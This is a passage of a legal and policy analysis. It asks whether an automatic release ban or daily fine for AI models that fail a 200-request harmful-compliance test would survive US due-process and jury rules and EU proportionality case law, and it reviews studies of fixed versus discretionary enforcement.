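None of these drivers or trainers persuaded the Court that the trigger for the penalty was itself unlawful, but a meat company persuaded a federal appeals court that the trigger in its case was. That case had little to do with hearings.

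In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) introduced Salmonella limits for meat plants. For ground beef, inspectors took a set of 53 samples, and a plant failed if six or more were positive. After three failures in a row, the department would treat the plant as insanitary and withdraw its inspectors, and the plant couldn't legally sell meat without them. The rule was fairly lenient. A plant with a true rate of 7.5%, the national average on which the limit was based, would fail a single set about 20% of the time, but would fail three in a row less than 1% of the time.

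Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company, failed the department's Salmonella tests three times, with 47% of its samples positive in the first round. It sued before the inspectors left, and won. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals noted that the statute let the department act when a plant prepared meat under "insanitary conditions" that might make it harmful. But Salmonella often arrives in the meat that a grinder buys, so a plant's result could depend on its suppliers rather than its hygiene. The department argued that Salmonella was a useful proxy for other germs and poor hygiene. The court held that the Salmonella limit measured the meat rather than the conditions in the plant, so the department had no power to withdraw inspectors from a plant for exceeding it.

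An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a statute lets it block models whose developers "failed to take adequate precautions", and the agency issues a rule that 20 compliant answers out of 200 are enough to block a model. A company that built its product on another developer's open-weight model could argue that it inherited the weakness and took every reasonable precaution. Another developer could argue that its content filter was the precaution and that the testers switched it off. Either might win, because the statute is about the developer's conduct and the test measures the model. The agency could also expect less deference from the courts than the USDA could in 2001, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

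Congress can solve this by putting the trigger in the statute. If the statute bans the release of any model that gives 20 compliant answers, nobody can argue that the ban goes beyond what Congress authorised. A developer would have to challenge the statute as unconstitutional, and courts usually uphold economic regulation that has a rational basis. The Illinois Secretary of State did replace discretion with an automatic rule by regulation, but that rule counted suspensions for traffic offences, which are plainly evidence of what the statute was about.

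But a trigger in a statute is harder to update. One compromise would be a statute that fixes the consequence and the threshold, states that a failing result is itself the ground for the ban, whatever caused it, and expressly lets an agency replace the 200 requests.

### When the testing equipment is at fault

New Jersey requires technicians to recalibrate its breath-test machines regularly. One step is to check the temperature of a test solution with a thermometer that meets federal measurement standards. In 2016 prosecutors charged a state police sergeant with skipping that step and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The machines he calibrated had produced more than 20,000 breath-test results.

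The state argued that the machines' other safeguards still made the results reliable. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court found that the state hadn't proved this and ruled the results inadmissible. It threw out the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty based on her result, without finding that her reading or anyone else's was wrong.

A developer could use that reasoning. The imagined clause applies only to a model tested "under the published protocol", so a result obtained any other way arguably doesn't trigger the ban. If testers used the wrong version of the model or skipped a required check on the grader, the developer might get the ban lifted without showing that the count was wrong. Every extra step in the protocol makes the test more reliable, but also gives a developer whose model fails one more thing to challenge.

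*Cassidy* also shows that individual hearings may do little about an error that affects every test. A driver who challenged a reading would have been shown a certificate stating that the machine was in order, and the problem surfaced only through a criminal case against the man who signed it. A biased AI grader would pose a similar problem, because each developer would see only its own transcripts, while the pattern might be obvious to someone who could see all of them. A law with automatic sanctions would therefore need regular outside audits of the testers and a way to reopen old results when an audit finds a fault.

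### Fines and the right to a jury

Suspending a licence and demanding money raise different constitutional questions. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" involving more than 20 dollars. In practice this covers the kinds of claim that courts of law once heard, but not those heard by courts of equity, which sat without juries and issued orders such as injunctions.

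In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this to a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found in an in-house proceeding that the fund manager George Jarkesy committed fraud, and had imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held that he was entitled to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the type of remedy mattered most. A civil penalty is meant to punish, so it is a matter for a court of law. The Court recognized an exception for "public rights", such as tax collection and immigration, but declined to extend it to a claim so similar to ordinary fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might call more than 200 statutes into question.

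The decision left it unclear whether an agency could still announce a fine before a jury had heard the case, a question the Court answered in June 2026. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then sued for refunds, arguing that no jury had found them liable. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and another rejected Verizon's claim.

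In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, but only by treating the agency's penalty orders as having much less legal force than they appeared to. A company that receives one doesn't have to pay. The FCC can't seize its assets, charge interest, penalise it for not paying, or hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, as if the FCC had made no findings. The SEC's penalties were different because the agency could enforce them at once, for example by taking part of a person's wages.

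So the government can still announce a fine without a jury, but it can't make anyone pay. The Congressional Research Service expects more companies to refuse payment and wait for a lawsuit, although litigation is expensive and an unpaid fine looks bad. Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* reports a similar expectation. It adds that the major carriers had paid nearly $200 million, partly because they thought they had to and partly to protect their reputation with the public and the FCC.

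Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with this reading of the law for the future but dissented because of how the government had treated the two companies. The government had written in its orders that they "shall" pay within 30 days, and no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a collection suit of this kind. The majority did not decide whether a company could get a refund if a misleading order had led it to pay. An agency that bills a developer after a failed test would be wise to state that payment is voluntary until a court orders it.

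### The release ban

The release ban in the imagined clause is closer to a licence suspension than to a fine, so it probably doesn't require a jury. It probably does require a hearing, provided the developer first shows that the ban takes something from it. A developer whose model is already on sale can easily show this, but one still waiting to release its model has a weaker claim, because it hasn't started the business that the ban would stop. A careful drafter would assume that due process applies to both.

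The private interest is large but not the kind courts protect most. A company whose model earns $100 million a year would lose about $3.8 million in a 14-day ban, and the government probably wouldn't repay it. But by the time of Eldridge's case, the Court had required a full hearing before a temporary loss only for welfare recipients, who might otherwise have nothing to live on, whereas an AI company can usually wait two weeks.

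The risk of error depends on what the law counts as an error. The clause bans models that give 20 compliant answers on the test, whatever their true rate. Some models with a true rate below 10% will fail by chance, but a model that really gave 20 such answers has still met the condition for a ban. The Court reasoned similarly in *Dixon*, where it said that revoking a licence wasn't "erroneous" merely because the driver might later qualify for a hardship permit. A developer would have a stronger case if it argued that the grader misread the answers. A test marked by a badly biased grader would probably not provide the "reasonably reliable basis" for acting first that *Mackey* requires.

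This makes the clause easier to defend as lawful than as fair. A law that required "adequate safeguards" and treated the test as evidence would lose some of that legal advantage. In an earlier licence case, *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia couldn't make a driver's fault relevant to a suspension and then refuse to consider it at the hearing. By the same reasoning, a developer under an "adequate safeguards" law would be entitled to present its content filter as evidence.

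The public interest would depend on what the 200 requests contain. The comparison with spoiled food and drunk drivers works well if the requests are for help with biological weapons, but not if most of them are for insults or pirated films. The Georgia law that the Court rejected was meant only to ensure that drivers could pay for accidents, and the Court later gave that as its reason for treating the law differently from those that keep dangerous drivers off the road.

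How soon a review must follow is easier to judge from the cases side by side:

| Case | What the person lost | Review afterwards | Was the wait acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mathews* | Monthly benefits, with back payments if he won | Decision after more than a year | Yes |
| *Dixon* | Driving licence, possibly indefinitely | Officials had 20 days from a request to schedule a hearing, for as early a date as practical | Yes |
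| *Mackey* | Driving licence for 90 days | Hearing the same day; decision in one or two days, or 7 to 10 by the driver's estimate | Yes |
| *Barchi* | Trainer's licence for 15 days | No assured date | No |

Courts would probably uphold an automatic ban with a hearing and decision within 14 days. The reviewer could consider only whether the testers miscounted or departed from the protocol, since the Massachusetts hearing was also limited to a few factual questions. The fully automatic form is doubtful because it provides no review. A developer could ask a court for an injunction, but it would have no assurance of a quick ruling, and the lack of that assurance made Barchi's suspension unconstitutional.

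The hearing would also make it harder to keep the test questions secret. Eldridge's representative could see everything in the file, and a developer can hardly contest 22 answers without seeing them. But once the developer has seen the questions, it can train its next model to refuse them. The reviewer could show the questions only to outside lawyers and experts who promise secrecy, or the testers could retire every question that comes up in a hearing. Retiring the questions is safer, but the testers would have to write new ones after each challenge.

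Developers would probably also argue that a ban on releasing software restricts free speech. The licence cases don't address that objection, and it could matter most for models whose weights the developer wants to publish.

### The daily fine

Under the clause, a developer "owes" a fixed sum for each day of breach. Read literally, the debt exists as soon as the developer releases the model. A court could instead read "owes" the way the Supreme Court read the Communications Act, which provides that violators "shall be liable" for a penalty. The Court took those words as permission for the government to sue rather than a duty to pay at once. On that reading, the fine would probably be valid under the Seventh Amendment, as long as the government had to prove the breach to a jury before it collected anything.

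A preliminary penalty order would almost certainly be invalid if the federal agency could take the money from the developer's account, or add interest and refuse to deal with the developer until it paid. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to rule out such pressure if it wants agencies to keep issuing these orders. It also describes an alternative that lets the company choose between a cheaper hearing at the agency and a trial in federal court.

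The jury would only have to decide whether the developer released the model and whether the model gave at least 20 compliant answers under the protocol. The penalty could then be calculated by multiplication. The law could probably also make the official test result prima facie evidence, which is enough to prove the point unless the developer rebuts it. In two cases from 1915 and 1920, the Court let juries receive an official's findings as prima facie evidence because the other side could still contest everything. A law that required the jury to accept the testers' count as final would be much riskier legally.

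Even if a federal fine is fixed in advance, the Justice Department must therefore decide to sue before it can be collected. The department may decline because the evidence is weak, staff are busy or the case is politically awkward, which brings back the uncertainty that an automatic sanction was supposed to remove. Congress could write that the department "shall" sue, but courts very rarely force prosecutors to bring a case. It could instead let the AI agency bring its own lawsuits, which would at least leave the decision with people whose job is to enforce this law. The FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement already depends on a lawsuit, and these rulings suggest that a larger penalty for a failed test would have to as well.

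State legislatures have more freedom to let agencies impose penalties without a jury trial because the Seventh Amendment doesn't bind state courts, although most state constitutions contain their own jury right. California's SB 53 avoids the question because the Attorney General has to go to court for any penalty.

The size of the fine could cause a separate legal problem. At $1 million a day, a developer that released a failed model and reached trial two years later would face about $730 million. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and a court might strike down that sum if the model had given 20 compliant answers and harmed nobody. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), courts have also been wary of penalties so heavy that companies dare not challenge the law. Here the developer can challenge the law safely by keeping the model off the market while it contests the test. That would be less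 true if the fine also applied to models already in use. For those models, the law could stop the fine from accumulating while a court considers a serious objection, and let the government ask a judge to order the model withdrawn in the meantime.

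## European court rulings on legal certainty and fixed penalties

The American cases are mostly about who must hear a dispute and how soon. European judges consider these questions too, but they look much more closely at whether the amount of a penalty fits the breach. They apply two principles, legal certainty and proportionality. Legal certainty means that people must be able to know in advance what the law requires and what follows from a breach. Under EU law, as RAND explains, proportionality requires that a measure serve a legitimate aim effectively, that no less restrictive measure work equally well, and that its burden not clearly outweigh its benefit.

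A fixed penalty improves legal certainty but is often disproportionate. Under the imagined clause, any developer can work out what 30 days of breach would cost. But the sum does not depend on how badly the model failed or how many people use it. Letting an official adjust the sum would make it fairer but harder to predict.

The main rulings apply two bodies of law. The Court of Justice of the EU interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom. Judges have accepted some fixed penalties and rejected others under both bodies of law.

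### Penalties that the courts accepted

The EU's emissions trading scheme requires companies to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted in the previous year. If they miss the 30 April deadline, they owe a fixed charge per tonne. In 2007 two Swedish companies in the Billerud group missed it, although they had enough allowances in their accounts. They blamed an internal administrative breakdown. Sweden's environment agency charged them €40 a tonne, which came to about €433,000 for one and €1.7 million for the other.

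In *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the companies had to surrender their emission allowances, so holding them was no defence. Only force majeure could excuse the companies, meaning unusual and unforeseeable events beyond their control that made compliance impossible. National courts could not reduce the penalty.

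The Court gave several reasons for finding the charge proportionate. Companies had four months to prepare and received nearly all their allowances free. The charge was about twice the expected market price of an allowance, and a strict, uniform penalty protected a new market from manipulation. National authorities could also send reminders. The Court reviewed the charge very lightly because the EU legislature had made a complex political and economic choice. It would overturn that choice only if it was manifestly wrong or its burdens were wholly out of proportion to its benefits.

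The Court remained strict in later rulings. Germany charged a closed brick factory and its liquidator more than €332,000 over missing allowances for 2011, according to Carbon Pulse. In *Bitter v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), the Court upheld that charge too and again stressed the legislature's broad discretion, according to InforMEA's *Bitter v Germany*. In *Luxaviation* (2020), the company had made an administrative error in good faith. According to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2020.1* (2020), neither good faith nor the principle of legitimate expectations, which protects people who relied on what the authorities led them to expect, was a defence.

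A case involving the sugar company Nordzucker limits these rulings. Nordzucker reported 40,288 tonnes of emissions for 2005, an independent verifier approved the report, and the company surrendered the matching number of allowances on time. The German authority then checked the report itself and found that Nordzucker had left out 2,673 tonnes from drying beet pulp. Nordzucker corrected the report and surrendered the extra allowances, but the authority still imposed a penalty of €106,920.

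In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), the Court held that the fixed charge didn't apply because Nordzucker had met its clear duty to surrender allowances for the emissions in its verified report. The Court refused to read the law as automatically penalising companies for breaching a duty that the law didn't clearly specify. It added that an automatic charge would be disproportionate, because a company acting in good faith couldn't predict with enough certainty what a later official check would find. Germany could still penalise a faulty report, but officials would have to consider the circumstances, including whether the company had acted honestly.

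The European Court of Human Rights accepted a different kind of standard penalty in *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002). In 1995 the Swedish Tax Authority raised the taxes of Velimir Janosevic, who ran a taxi firm, after an audit and added surcharges of 161,261 kronor. Swedish law set these surcharges at a standard percentage of the extra tax, usually 20% or 40%, whether or not the taxpayer had been careless or dishonest.

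Although Swedish law didn't treat the surcharges as criminal, the Court did, so Janosevic was entitled to the presumption of innocence. It found, by six votes to one, that Sweden had not breached that right. Sweden needed standard rules because it processed so many tax returns, and the system had two safeguards. Officials had to waive a surcharge if the mistake was excusable or the result would be manifestly unreasonable, and courts could re-examine the facts as well as the law.

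Sweden still lost on delay. Janosevic asked for a review in March 1996, and a court declared him bankrupt that June. The Tax Authority took almost three years to reconsider its decision, and no court ruled on the surcharges until December 2001. The Court found that Sweden had denied him effective access to a court. It also said that collecting large surcharges before a court has ruled calls for "strict scrutiny", since a refund may not make up for the damage. But nobody had collected any money from Janosevic, and his unpaid taxes alone would have bankrupted him. Judge Wilhelmina Thomassen wrote that she would have found a breach of the presumption of innocence if the surcharges had been decisive in the bankruptcy.

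### Penalties that the courts rejected

In March 2009 Hungarian customs officers stopped the lorry driver Márton Urbán on his way to Romania. They checked 15 discs from his tachograph, a device that records driving time and distance, and found that one was missing the odometer reading for the end of the journey. They fined him 100,000 forints (about €332), almost a month's average take-home pay. Hungary charged the same sum for every breach of the rules on these discs, however serious.

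The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this fine in *Urbán v Vám- és Pénzügyőrség Észak-alföldi Regionális Parancsnoksága* (2012). It accepted that Hungary could punish drivers without proving fault. But leaving out the number had almost no effect on road safety, and it couldn't have hidden anything because the number was also on the bill of lading. By then, Hungary had introduced a graduated scale, with a fine of 30,000 forints for comparable omissions. The Court also objected that officials couldn't reduce the old fine to suit the facts of a case, so a scale may not be enough on its own.

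The EU court also found Hungary's flat motorway fines of about 150,000 forints disproportionate, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *EU court rules motorway fines violate principle of proportionality*. One lorry driver was fined after missing a turning because of a navigation error and driving an extra five kilometres. A ruling against a country doesn't necessarily end its whole system of penalties, though. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Posting of workers* (2022), national courts may keep applying a disproportionate system as long as they make sure the penalties are proportionate.

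The English case is closer to the imagined clause, because the government faced an urgent problem and the penalty seemed to work. From 2000, lorry drivers and haulage companies owed £2,000 for each person found hidden in their vehicles on arrival in Britain. To escape the penalty, they had to prove that they had acted under duress, or that they neither knew nor should have suspected that someone was hidden and had properly operated an effective system of checks. At Dover, officials found 1,470 hidden people in March 2000, the month before the scheme began there, and 588 in April 2001.

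In *International Transport Roth GmbH v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2002), a majority of the England and Wales Court of Appeal found the scheme incompatible with the Convention. Lord Justice Simon Brown objected mainly to the combination of three features. Carriers had to prove their innocence, nobody could lower the penalty for a driver who was poor or only slightly careless, and officials could hold the lorry as security before a court had ruled. A carrier that later won would usually get no compensation for the time without its vehicle. The average penalty was about £12,000, and one person was paying off £6,000 at £40 a month over 12½ years.

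Simon Brown accepted that softening the scheme would make it significantly less effective, but still considered the scheme too unfair to allow. The judgment also describes three cases in which drivers found people in their vehicles when already on the motorway to London. The drivers would have escaped any penalty if they hadn't called the police, so the penalty gave them the same reason to keep quiet that an automatic sanction gives developers.

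The government later dropped the fines against the carriers in the case, refunded their storage and security costs, and returned their vehicles, according to Commercial Motor's *Home Office dodges a legal bullet over Roth precedent*. It refused to pay damages.

Simon Brown had helped uphold a fixed penalty of the same size in 1999, in an English case that didn't consider human rights. Since 1991 airlines and ferry companies had owed £2,000 for each passenger they brought to Britain without proper documents. In *Roth*, he explained how the two schemes differed. Airlines only had to check documents at boarding, whereas hauliers had to guard a vehicle for an entire journey. Airlines could also afford the penalty more easily, and the government couldn't hold their aircraft while they disputed it.

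### What separates the two groups

| Case | Breach | Penalty | Excuses | Could anyone reduce it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Billerud* | Missing a known deadline | €40 a tonne | Force majeure | No | Accepted |
| *Nordzucker* | Error in a verified report, found later | €40 a tonne | Force majeure | No | Fixed charge didn't apply |
| *Janosevic* | Incorrect tax return | Usually 20% or 40% of the extra tax | Excusable mistake; manifestly unreasonable result | Yes | Accepted, but review took too long |
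| *Urbán* | Any breach of the disc rules | 100,000 forints | None that helped | No | Amount rejected |
| *Roth* | Carrying a hidden entrant | £2,000 per person | Duress; no knowledge and effective checks | No | Rejected |

The most important factor seems to be how closely the amount follows the seriousness of the breach. A court's power to lower the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because *Billerud* allowed no reduction. A charge per tonne rises with the shortfall, and a tax surcharge rises with the unpaid tax. Urbán's fine was the same however serious the breach. The penalty in *Roth* rose with the number of people in the lorry, but that number is a poor measure of the driver's carelessness, since six people can climb in through one badly locked door.

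Judges seem willing to accept rules that allow very few excuses when the duty is simple and the penalty closely matches the breach. But if the duty is open-ended, or the penalty could ruin someone who made a small mistake, they expect the rules to provide a way to consider the circumstances.

Who wrote the penalty also matters. The Court of Justice deferred to the EU legislature over the emissions charge, but Urbán's fine came from a Hungarian government decree under an EU regulation that required national penalties to be proportionate. An automatic AI fine would therefore be safest in an EU regulation that the Parliament and Council had debated and adopted. The same fine in a Commission decision or a national decree would probably face a stricter test.

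The daily fine is easier to justify than the accepted penalties because a developer that releases a model after officials have told it about a failed test has broken a simple rule on purpose, whereas the Billerud companies had only made an administrative mistake. However, it is harder to justify in another respect, since its amount does not depend on how far the model exceeded the threshold.

### What an automatic fine would need under the AI Act

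The AI Act doesn't currently allow a fixed daily fine. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A fixed daily sum measures duration exactly, but it reflects nature and gravity only if the legislature accounted for them when setting the amount.

The Parliament and Council would first have to create a precise duty. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks, so a bad test result alone isn't a breach. The new duty could forbid a developer to release a model after official notice that it had reached the threshold. They would also have to exempt this duty from the Act's case-by-case weighing and from the requirement that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and change "may" to "must" in Article 101.

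A scale would then have to replace the single sum, and the fine could rise with the number of compliant answers and the developer's turnover. The emissions charge is a guide to how large the fine could be, since it was about twice the expected cost of compliance per tonne. For the developer in the earlier example, whose model earns about $274,000 a day, a comparable fine would be about $548,000 a day.

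The scale would also need a ceiling. Kliemt.blog, an employment law blog, describes a ruling in which the Court of Justice rejected Austrian fines that had a set minimum and could be multiplied by the number of employees, with no maximum. The fines were for infringements such as failing to keep payroll documents, and failure to pay could lead to prison, so they were harsher in some ways than the imagined clause. The AI Act's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would serve as a ceiling. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, and a fine of €1 million a day would reach it after 300 days.

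The law should also state what counts as one breach. In *Prefettura Ufficio territoriale del governo di Firenze v MI and TB* (2021), the Court of Justice held that drivers who couldn't produce their tachograph sheets for the current day and the previous 28 days owed a single penalty, however many sheets were missing. A developer that offers the same failed model in three sizes would want to know whether it owes one daily fine or three.

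Finally, the law would need to allow the developer some excuses and an appeal to a court. Force majeure might be enough of an excuse if the fine applied only after notice of a failed test. A power to waive manifestly unreasonable fines, as in Sweden, would make the law safer but leave some discretion in place. The Court of Justice should keep its power to cancel or change fines. The law could also let developers provide a bank guarantee while they appeal, so that nobody collects the fine before a court has ruled. A leading AI company should be able to provide a guarantee, although Janosevic could not.

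The current system also creates legal uncertainty. Uuk points out that the Act and the Commission's draft procedural rules of March 2026 both refer to periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but neither sets out their grounds, procedure or maximum. A developer could more easily estimate what it might owe under the imagined clause.

A refund with interest can largely repair a mistaken fine, but nothing equivalent exists for weeks off the market under a mistaken release ban. In *Roth*, a haulier that couldn't provide security could get its vehicle released only by showing both a significant doubt about the penalty and a compelling need for the vehicle. A rule that let a reviewer lift a ban within 14 days solely because the count was wrong would be much easier to defend.

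### A public rule and a secret test

If the 200 requests are kept secret, developers cannot train their models on them, but they also cannot check in advance whether a model will pass. The Court of Justice said in the 2021 tachograph case that people must be able to find out which conduct is punishable and what the penalty is.

Secret tests can be compatible with legal certainty, because a person can know a rule without knowing how officials will check it. Drivers know the speed limit even though the police don't have to tell them where the cameras are. But drivers can also check their speed on a speedometer, and a developer needs a similar way to check its own compliance.

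The timing of the official test matters most. If the test always takes place before release and the developer learns the result by then, a developer that releases a failed model knows that it is breaking the law and what it will owe. Keeping the test questions secret makes it hard to predict whether a model will be banned, but it doesn't make the fine for releasing a banned model hard to predict.

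A secret test after release is much more of a problem. Suppose an accredited laboratory tests a model and counts 15 compliant answers, the developer releases it, and six months later the regulator runs 200 new requests and counts 22. If the daily fine ran from the day of release, the developer would already owe six months of fines. This is very close to *Nordzucker*, where a company relied on an independent check and an official one later contradicted it. The two results could differ by chance, because a model with a true rate of 8% has about an 18% chance of failing a new set even if it passed the last one.

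A drafter can avoid this by starting the fine only after the developer has been notified of the new result and has had a few days to withdraw the model. The ban could still begin at once. A developer that cheated on the earlier test, or knew it was invalid, should lose this protection, although someone would then have to decide whether the developer had acted in good faith.

#### Publishing everything except the questions

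The law can publish the threshold, the number of requests, the kinds of harm they cover, the number of attempts and the marking guide. It can also publish retired questions, as exam boards do with old papers. Developers could then build practice tests to gauge whether their models would pass.

A practice test can't remove chance, so developers would have to leave a margin. A model with a true rate of 6% still fails the official test about 1.8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% about 0.3%. A developer that wanted to be fairly sure of passing would aim for 6% or less, although the law permits anything under 10%. That may be good for safety, but the real standard would be stricter than the written one, and the legislature should say so.

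This also works only if the practice questions resemble the secret ones. If the secret set contains a type of attack that the published description doesn't mention, a developer could reasonably argue that it had no way to know what the law required.

#### Who keeps the questions

A regulator that writes, keeps and marks a secret test could choose harder questions for a company it dislikes. That risk would be lower if an independent body held a large pool of requests and drew 200 at random for each test. Before the test, that body could publish a digital fingerprint of the set, a short code that would reveal any later change to it.

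The people with access would also need to be independent of the developers. The Commission's draft rules cover an expert's contracts with developers over the previous 12 months, but Uuk criticises them for leaving out ties such as research funding and advisory roles, and for not requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest. Uuk also wants a 12-month ban on working for developers after an appointment ends. This would help keep a test secret, since an evaluator who moves to an AI company knows the questions. A year may be too short if the pool of questions is used for longer than that.

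#### Access after a failed test

Secure custody keeps the test questions secret only until a developer contests a failed test. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right to know the accusation in detail and to have adequate means to prepare a defence. *Janosevic* suggests that these rights can apply to a fine even if national law doesn't call it criminal. A court also can't fully review the facts if it sees only the numerical result, 22.

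The testers would usually have to disclose and retire only 22 of the 200 requests, because the developer has no reason to dispute the 178 answers that the graders marked as refusals. If the developer argues that the whole set was unrepresentative, its experts would need to see all 200. A pool of 10,000 requests could supply 50 complete sets, which should last for some time in an industry with few leading developers, as long as full disclosure is rare.

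### Thresholds that change as models improve

A threshold that is sensible one year may be useless the next. If most new models comply with only 2% of harmful requests, a 10% limit catches almost none of them, and the legislature will want to lower it. Legal certainty allows this but requires clear dates and enough warning.

The emissions scheme gave companies time to adapt by setting the penalty at €40 a tonne instead of €100 for its first three years, which the Court called the scheme's only flexibility on the penalty. An AI law could similarly set a lower fine for the first year after a threshold changes and give models already on sale a grace period.

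Giving developers notice takes time, though, and the American chip rules showed how much damage a slow update can do. The best compromise may be to apply a stricter threshold to the ban on new releases within weeks, because developers can respond by delaying release. The fine for models already on the market could follow several months later.

New questions can also make the rule stricter while the threshold stays at 20. If the testers add cleverer attacks, an unchanged model might go from 16 compliant answers to 24. The testers could correct for this by running the old and new sets on the same group of older models and adjusting the threshold until both sets were equally hard to pass. But if real attackers have become cleverer too, the correction would hide an increase in danger. In that case, the regulator should let the rule become stricter and announce the change in advance.

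Automatic formulas are riskier. A law might forbid any model that performs worse than the average of its five leading competitors. The standard would keep pace with technology, but a developer's liability would depend on other companies' unreleased models, whose performance it can't foresee. A schedule that lowers the limit from 10% to 7% and then 5% over three years would be much more predictable, although the legislature would have to guess how fast safeguards will improve.

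## Studies comparing fixed and discretionary enforcement

No country has tried automatic sanctions for failed AI evaluations, so the evidence on whether they would work comes from studies of factory inspections, sewage plants, drink-driving, lawn watering and schools, where officials gained or lost some discretion. None of them tests every part of the imagined clause, and most look at a single decision, such as whom to inspect or how much to charge.

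### What officials know that a rule does not

The best evidence for discretion comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 960 industrial plants. For about half of them, the regulator doubled the number of inspections but had to assign the extra ones at random. According to the research network J-PAL, each of these plants got one inspection at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

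Doubling the inspections improved compliance only slightly, probably because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits that inspectors chose themselves. Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to model how the regulator picks its targets. Half the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while those that looked dirtiest might get ten. In the model, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

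This is strong evidence about how officials choose where to look, but it doesn't show that they choose penalties well once they have found a violation. The advantage would also be smaller for frontier AI, because an agency that deals with a handful of developers can test every model before release instead of guessing which ones need it. The agency's knowledge would matter more in deciding what to test beyond the 200 requests.

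American water regulators set very different penalties when they have discretion. A researcher who reviewed ten years of federal Clean Water Act penalties with a colleague wrote in The Invading Sea (2023) that some companies paid far more than others for the same behaviour. The researcher called this unfair and possibly unconstitutional.

Violations that look alike in the records may differ in ways that matter. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied violations and penalties recorded at 228 Californian sewage plants between 2000 and 2014. In their model, the regulator sets a schedule of penalties for each plant, weighing the harm from pollution, the plant's costs and the difficulty of imposing a penalty. Each plant then decides how much effort to put into complying. Administrative changes around 2006 made penalties more likely without much changing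 the plants' own costs, so Kang and Silveira could infer the costs of compliance from how the plants reacted.

Kang and Silveira estimate that if every plant faced a regulator with the same priorities, the spread in penalties would shrink by only 11%, and the true figure could be zero. Most of the spread came from differences in plants' compliance costs.

Kang and Silveira also predicted that if the regulator had to use the same penalty schedule for every plant, violations would fall by 6% and total penalties would rise by 1%. But some plants would violate more, including large ones and those in counties where voters had supported spending on clean water. The paper also lists plants that pose a high threat to water quality, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. A schedule tailored to each plant could achieve the same 6% reduction with 2.5% less in penalties, which is a fairly small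 saving to give up for treating every plant alike.

The model's assumptions favor discretion. The regulator knows the range of costs each plant might face and uses that knowledge as well as it can, so restricting it can only make things worse by its own standards. The public may not be worse off if its priorities differ from the regulator's. Kang and Silveira therefore tried a "green regulator", which puts a high value on compliance at every plant and has little reluctance to impose penalties. Violations fell by half and penalties rose by 77%. In this model, the regulator's strictness matters far more than whether it treats every plant the same. If the same is true for AI, the main benefit of an automatic sanction would be to supply strictness that officials lack, and a lenient threshold would remove that benefit.

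### A mandatory fine that officials often didn't impose

California has already tried something like the imagined clause's fine. Since 2000, the state's water boards have had to charge at least $3,000 for each serious violation of a discharge permit. The law defines a serious violation as exceeding the limit by 40% for pollutants such as suspended solids, or by 20% for a group that includes copper and cyanide. Smaller violations also count if a plant commits four or more within six months. The boards may charge more than the minimum, but they can't waive it for an ordinary violation.

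The penalties were mandatory, but the boards still had to impose them. For violations between 2000 and 2002, Kang and Silveira found that the boards had penalised only 42% within four years. The average penalty per violation at the start of that period was $2,249, below the legal minimum because so many plants paid nothing. Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* that by 2007 more than 12,000 violations at over 450 facilities had led to no action. The boards were short of staff and reliable data, and the law gave them no deadline. One wastewater manager said the city received about six years of violations "all in one lump".

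In 2008 the state began to clear the backlog by letting facilities acknowledge their violations and pay the fine without a formal case. By March 2009 it had dealt with 99% of the old violations. The size of the fine stayed the same, so this was close to a test of the certainty of being fined alone.

The results were mixed. Late reports from private sites such as factories fell sharply, but this comes from a simple before-and-after comparison. Treves and colleagues compared pollution from California's public sewage plants with pollution from a weighted mix of plants in 33 other states, and found no effect on ammonia, solids or oxygen-depleting waste. Pathogens may have fallen, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12).

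The most likely reason is that filing a report on time costs almost nothing, while cleaner water can require a new plant. "You can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000," one operator told the researchers. Another city budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines. The small city of Pismo Beach rebuilt its plant after about $375,000 in fines and a lot of bad publicity, but the work cost $14 million, equal to nearly 4,700 minimum fines. Paso Robles couldn't meet its salt limits because residents' water softeners put salt into the sewers. It paid nearly $1 million in fines while its violations kept rising, and complied only after a $49 million upgrade.

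The study's pollution data start in 2004, so it measures the effect of the 2008 push and not of the original law. It also tracks average pollution relative to the limits, and that average was well within them, so the study might miss an improvement at the worst plants. One of the researchers helps enforce the programme, which makes the disappointing result a little more convincing.

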